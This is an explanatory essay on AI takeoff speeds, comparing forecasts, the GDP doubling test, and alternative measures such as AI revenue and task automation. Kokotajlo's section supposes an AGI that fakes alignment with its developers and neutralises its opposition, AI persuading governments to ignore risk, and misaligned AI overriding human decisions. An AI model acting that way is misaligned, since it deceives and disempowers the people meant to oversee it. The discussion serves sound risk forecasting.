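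His timelines have since shortened. Lifland and colleagues, who include Kokotajlo, now all expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately and substantially slow development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually everything will exist before 2028. If it did, and a one-year doubling of output began immediately afterwards, a slow takeoff would require the world economy to grow by about 83% in 2027.

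Others are less confident, but many take the possibility seriously. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano now sees a one in three chance, on the current trajectory, of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. In another interview, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the AI researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which would leave plenty of time for a four-year doubling.

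These forecasts are about what AI can do, but the deadline for a four-year doubling depends on when output first doubles in a single year. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who worry less about AI expect AGI very soon but think the world will take very long to transform. If AI surpassed every expert in 2027 but the first one-year doubling did not begin until 2035, the four-year doubling could start as late as 2031. So short AI timelines favour a fast takeoff only if explosive growth follows soon after.

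Many economists doubt that a four-year doubling will come first. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, agree that AI capabilities are already exploding, but they consider growth above 10% in advanced economies extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. At 4.5%, output would take about 16 years to double.

Other forecasts vary widely. Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists 14, for various countries and regions, and in 12 of them AI adds less than three percentage points to annual growth. The two exceptions are economic models that assume or predict far more automation. In one, by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, output grows by about 18% a year if full automation takes 20 years, and doubles every four years if automation takes five years. The other predicts 30% growth by 2035, although Erdil,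 its lead author, does not expect growth that high so soon.

If Moll and Imas are right, neither doubling will happen before the late 2030s. They expect AI to affect growth with long and variable lags, which could make a slow takeoff more likely. Yudkowsky also expects long lags, but he thinks they will hold growth down only until an AI is powerful enough to bypass them.

Which of them is right may depend on the kind of delay. An AI that had seized power could ignore regulations, so the delays they cause could end suddenly. It would be harder to shorten the time it takes to build power stations and chip factories.

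## Does GDP capture what matters about takeoff?

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues that world output is a poor guide both to when AI becomes dangerous and to whether people will have had a chance to prepare. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how output will grow, but Kokotajlo's objection would apply even if everyone agreed about that.

### The point of no return

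Kokotajlo thinks the date that matters for safety is the *point of no return*, the day people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. It could be the day a developer releases a dangerous system, the day that system finishes training, or a day years earlier when weaker AI makes a bad outcome hard to avoid. He expects people to lose influence gradually rather than on a single day.

Faster growth would come from advances in AI, since Kokotajlo sees nothing else, such as fusion power or space mining, that is likely to speed up the world economy within twenty years. The point of no return would also come from advances in AI. But the two may depend on different AI abilities, and each would follow those abilities after its own delay. They would coincide only if both the abilities and the delays roughly matched, and Kokotajlo thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who expects this.

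He lists many ways the point of no return could come first. Automating much of the economy requires AI that is cheaper than human workers, whereas a single AI costing $1 million a day could be the power behind a political faction. New factories and products take years to develop, but seizing power can be faster, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An AI might not even need to seize power if it could persuade governments to keep ignoring the few people who worry about it. Rival superpowers might also keep their best AI off the market, or AI persuasion tools might damage public reasoning so badly that people could no longer deal with the problem.

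Kokotajlo says these arguments are not conclusive, and that growth could also speed up first. He adds that if all the important skills arrive together, AI will go quickly from doing nothing important to doing everything, and output will rise too late to serve as a warning. If they arrive separately, he says, the dangerous ones may come before or after the profitable ones. The first case is a good reason not to use GDP as a warning, but it is no objection to using the doubling test to classify takeoffs. Output would jump without a four-year doubling first, and the test would correctly class the takeoff as fast.

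### Five features of a slow takeoff

Kokotajlo would define a slow takeoff by conditions in the period leading up to the first major point of no return that AI might cause. The more of these conditions hold, the slower the takeoff:

- There are warning shots, meaning smaller failures that people can learn from before a catastrophic one.
- The most important AI systems differ from one another, and are not all copies of one model.
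- Many more people are alarmed about AI.
- Progress is spread across many projects.
- The world is already strange, with many important things happening fast.

He admits that this definition is too vague to settle a bet, but he would rather sharpen it than use a precise definition that measures the wrong thing. He expects the five features to correlate with the result of the doubling test, though probably not strongly, and describes two scenarios in which the two give different results.

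In one scenario, new technology takes years to spread widely enough to affect world output. Weaker AI is already very profitable, there have been plenty of warning shots, and everyone is alarmed. Then someone builds an AGI that only pretends to share its developers' goals, and it neutralises its opposition before the earlier inventions have spread. Economic growth later goes from 3% to 300% without stopping at 30%. The doubling test would classify this takeoff as fast, even though it has all the features of a slow one.

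In the other scenario, a government requisitions the country's major computing centres and works with a leading company to build a human-level AGI. The AGI costs $10,000 per hour of thought, or about $20 million for a working year, so it can't replace many workers. It can still neutralise its opposition, and the point of no return soon passes. High costs and other bottlenecks then slow the AGI's effect on the economy, and output doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year. The test therefore classes this takeoff as slow, although hardly anyone had time to prepare.

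The second scenario shows that the test lacks a rule about when the four-year doubling must happen relative to the danger. Four years of 19% growth help people prepare only if they can still change the outcome. Requiring the doubling to finish before the point of no return would fix this, but people might not recognise that point when it came.

### Conquest before industry

Kokotajlo's main precedent is European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, and it was fairly clear that nobody else could do much to stop them. The Industrial Revolution is usually dated from about 1760, and Kokotajlo sees world growth picking up only around 1850. Christiano once described a slow takeoff as like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. If that is right, Kokotajlo argued, the equivalent of these conquests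 could happen before growth visibly changes.

Christiano replied that growth had already changed by 1700. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, which he considered very fast by earlier standards, and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Spain's population growth sped up less. World population growth doubled from 0.09% to 0.18% a year, though these figures are shakier.

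Kokotajlo objected that world output had grown by more than 0.14% a year in several earlier centuries. Christiano pointed out that sustaining such a rate is much harder than reaching it. If output had grown at 0.14% a year from 5000 BC to AD 1000, it would have increased about 4,000-fold, but the usual rough estimates are nearer 50-fold.

Kokotajlo then accepted that his imagined observer, who notices nothing unusual until 1700, was "seeming pretty silly". He also agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, because growth would probably speed up there first. He concluded that the Industrial Revolution supported his case less than he had thought, but he still believed the point of no return could plausibly come well before growth accelerated. He stood by the essay in a later review. He reported that Christiano still expected growth to speed up first,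 partly because AI products will take much less time to develop than past products did.

The concession weakens the precedent, but the argument about different delays does not depend on that precedent. Shorter product cycles would help GDP capture what matters about takeoff only if AI also spread through the economy faster than it gained political or military power.

### What real GDP leaves out

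Even if output were the right thing to track, official figures might not reflect what AI had done. John Wentworth's *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021) describes an economy that produces only apples and brass. In the first year, it makes three units of each, at $1 per unit. Then a new technique cuts the price of brass to 10 cents, and people make 15 units of it, while the price and output of apples stay the same.

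At the old prices, output rises from $6 to $18, or threefold. At the new prices, it rises from $3.30 to $4.50, or 1.36-fold. So the same event counts as a one-year doubling at the old prices but falls far short of one at the new prices.

Wentworth argues that statistics based on recent prices mostly track goods that technology has not transformed. American real GDP has grown only about sixfold since 1960, although the price of a transistor has fallen by a factor of a trillion, by his conservative estimate. He expects GDP to look smooth even after a huge jump in AI, because whatever AI had not made cheap would dominate the figures.

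Commenters under the post pointed out that many countries have replaced a single fixed set of prices with *chain-weighting*, which updates the prices every year and links the annual growth rates together. The American method takes the geometric mean of the two answers, which is about 2.02 for apples and brass, just over a doubling. Chain-weighting makes the choice of base year much less important, but a good still loses weight as people spend a smaller share of their money on it. Brass falls from half of spending to a third in a single year, so the next improvement in brass would count for less.

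Some commenters thought GDP should give less weight to a good as it becomes cheap and plentiful. In 1960 people used transistors to plan routes to the Moon, and now many transistors run games, so an extra one is worth less. One commenter showed that if people always spend the same share of their income on each good, real GDP tracks their welfare perfectly, however far any price falls. Wentworth replied that he was interested in forecasting AI, not in measuring welfare. His reply seems right for the doubling test, because a world can become dangerous and unfamiliar without its people becoming much better off.

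Another commenter imagined a pill that adds 30 years of healthy life. If it starts out expensive and slowly gets cheaper, GDP rises. If it is almost free from the first day, it adds little to GDP and wipes out much of the healthcare industry, so GDP might fall. The commenter concluded that "GDP growth has slow takeoff built in as an assumption."

### Gradual progress that shows up late

The post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues that GDP could appear to leap even if AI progress is gradual. If AI starts as a tiny part of the economy and grows much faster than the rest, it will barely affect total output until it is nearly as large as everything else.

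Christiano replied with his model, in which AI output triples each year. With human output growing at 3%, AI goes from about 1% of the economy to half of it in the four years before the first one-year doubling. Total output grows by about 6%, 10%, 23% and 52% in those years, and then by 100%. This narrowly counts as a slow takeoff, but the post is right that it would look sudden, because nearly all the growth comes in the last two years.

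The result depends heavily on how fast AI output grows:

| Annual growth in AI output | Growth of the economy in the four years before the first one-year doubling | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 3.1-fold | slow |
| 3-fold | 2.2-fold | slow |
| 4-fold | 1.7-fold | fast |

The dividing line is about 3.2-fold. If AI output only doubles each year, total output never quite doubles within a year.

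The model assumes that AI and people are perfect substitutes. If they are complements, AI makes people more productive before it can replace them, so output starts rising earlier. Later, the work that still needs people holds growth back. For example, if total output were proportional to the square root of the product of AI output and human output, tripling AI output every year would raise total output by about 76% a year, and doubling total output in one year would require AI output to grow almost fourfold. Christiano also expects shortages of computers to slow takeoff, since doubling the supply of AI researchers would not double research results.

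He mentions an effect in the other direction. Few people work on AI research, but a large share of AI systems might. If half of all AI labour went into improving AI, progress would start to speed up when AI was doing the work of millions of people, long before it matched the work of billions.

The result of the test could then depend on how statisticians price AI research relative to other intellectual work. For this reason, Christiano expects takeoff to be fast by some measures of output and possibly slow by others. He would prefer to use the valuations of imaginary "alien accountants" who could assess the research's long-run worth, and by those he thinks a fast takeoff is fairly unlikely. Their valuations may be closer to what he meant in 2018, but using them gives up the test's main advantage, that anyone could apply it using published figures.

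### AI revenue before explosive growth

In 2023 Christiano suggested tracking the revenue of general AI systems, which changes earlier than GDP. On the slow view, this revenue reaches tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. On the fast view, it is only between $10 million and $10 trillion by then. The low end is the case where ten people in a basement build the decisive system.

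He treated the fast view as predicting that explosive growth was equally likely to begin in each of the six tenfold steps in this range. Reaching $1 billion, two steps in, without explosive growth therefore had a two-thirds chance on the fast view and was practically certain on the slow view. The evidence favours slow takeoff by 3 to 2.

| AI revenue reached without explosive growth | Share of the range used up | Evidence for slow over fast |
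|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 33% | 1.5 to 1 |
| $100 billion | 67% | 3 to 1 |
| $200 billion | 72% | 3.5 to 1 |
| $1 trillion | 83% | 6 to 1 |

Christiano guessed that revenue would be around $1 billion in 2023. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning at a rate of $105 billion a year by August 2026, and cites an estimate of nearly $200 billion for all generative AI. On Christiano's assumptions, the evidence now favors slow takeoff by about 3.5 to 1.

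He warned that revenue depends on unimportant accounting choices, and suggested that costs might be a more robust measure. For example, Anthropic counts the full price when a customer buys its AI through a cloud provider, while OpenAI counts only its own share of certain partner sales (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). OpenAI's annualised revenue is $50 billion by its own method and about $70 billion by Anthropic's. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The combined total is $118 billion or $138 billion, depending on the method used for OpenAI. The difference hardly matters on a logarithmic scale, since it moves the odds only from 3.1 to 3.2.

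A more serious difficulty is that Christiano's calculation uses the size of AI revenue, which favours a slow takeoff, and ignores how fast that revenue is growing. You and Bye report that the two companies' combined revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and grew 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026. If AI output kept growing at that pace until it rivalled human output, the substitution model would give a fast takeoff.

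Growth may well slow before then. Even at a threefold rate, You and Bye calculate, frontier AI would take about six years to reach the size of today's world economy, and they don't consider that a reasonable forecast. Revenue may also understate AI's contribution to output, because customers may gain much more than they pay.

### Does fast takeoff predict anything about revenue?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that Christiano had attributed to him a prediction he hadn't made. Byrnes believes that AGI will need something importantly different from today's language models. He expects a fast takeoff after that discovery, but he can't infer from this how much other software will earn, just as physicists can't infer the half-life of tritium from the conservation of energy.

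Christiano answered that if other AI transforms the world before AGI arrives, takeoff is slow and AGI is no longer the main thing to worry about. Anyone who predicts a fast takeoff therefore also predicts that earlier AI will have a limited impact. If they think its revenue will level off, they should say where, and why $1 trillion would be possible but $10 trillion would not.

Byrnes replied that $1 billion in revenue was never in doubt. Translation alone is supposedly a $60 billion industry, and tourists were already using poor machine translation in the 1990s. The slow view's distinctive prediction is revenue in the tens of trillions, and he did not think $1 billion was evidence for that. Christiano disagreed, since he had not found it obvious in advance that systems trained to imitate people could handle customer support or write useful code.

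Christiano and Byrnes each have a point. If someone who expects a fast takeoff had spread their prediction evenly from $100 billion to $10 trillion, revenue reaching $200 billion would favour slow takeoff by only about 1.2 to 1, instead of 3.5 to 1. Most of Christiano's evidence comes from the low end of his range, which Byrnes never found plausible. But Byrnes's defence weakens as revenue rises, because at $5 trillion even the narrower range would favour slow takeoff by more than 6 to 1.

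Christiano acknowledged that evidence of this kind can never favour fast takeoff before it happens. If Alice expects the world to end at a fixed time and Bob expects it to end at a random time before then, Bob's view becomes less likely every day the world survives.

### Measuring abilities directly

Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy measures takeoff by the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from adopting the AI and could adopt it within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run the copies needed.

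Davidson's starting point is AI that can automate 20% of cognitive tasks. He chose 20% because AI might reach 5% through one success, such as driving, and might already be transforming the world at 50%. He estimates that AI at the 20% level could add about $10 trillion a year to world GDP, since workers receive roughly half of the $100 trillion total.

This measure would register a takeoff before GDP did, because it counts AI as soon as organisations *could* use it profitably. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guesses that AI's abilities will go from 20% to 100% in about three years, while its use in the economy will take about ten to go from 20% to over 95%, provided the AI is aligned. If it isn't, he expects its impact to grow faster than its abilities, because AI systems could override human decisions about where to use them. He also gives a chance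 of about 15% that AI will be able to disempower humanity before it adds $3 trillion a year to the economy. The world economy grows by about that much in an ordinary year, so Kokotajlo's worry is still plausible on Davidson's figures.

The drawback is that nobody publishes the percentage of tasks AI could automate. Davidson says it will be hard to measure in practice, and the set of tasks changes as the economy does. There would be more room to disagree about whether AI could automate 20% of tasks than about last year's GDP.

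In a 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes tracking physical technology instead of GDP. The unit is a year of progress at the average human pace of the past two decades, across fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She asks how many such years of progress would happen in each calendar year if AI could do all the intellectual work in those fields from 2028.

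On the fast view, physical technology would change little while AI improved itself, then advance by centuries within months or less. On the slow view, AI would first have to automate the factories and equipment that AI development relies on, so progress would speed up more gradually and people would see it coming. Sceptics expect only a modest change. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) discusses Cotra's claim that such advanced physical technologies could follow soon after AI automates research, and calls for more careful thought about what building them would require.

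Cotra's measure tracks military power more closely than GDP does. If a six-month lead in AI put a country centuries ahead in weapons, that country could probably impose its will on everyone else, whether or not it sold anything. But if the fast view is right, the measure would give no earlier warning than GDP, and there is no agreed way to count years of progress across different fields.

In Kokotajlo's first scenario, revenue and Davidson's measure would both show AI progress earlier than the doubling test does, because weaker AI is profitable and capable for years before output accelerates. Neither would work in his second scenario, where an AGI that costs $10,000 an hour earns little and could not profitably automate most jobs, so it would barely register on either measure when it passed the point of no return. To detect that case, someone would have to test the most capable systems directly,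 however much they cost to run.
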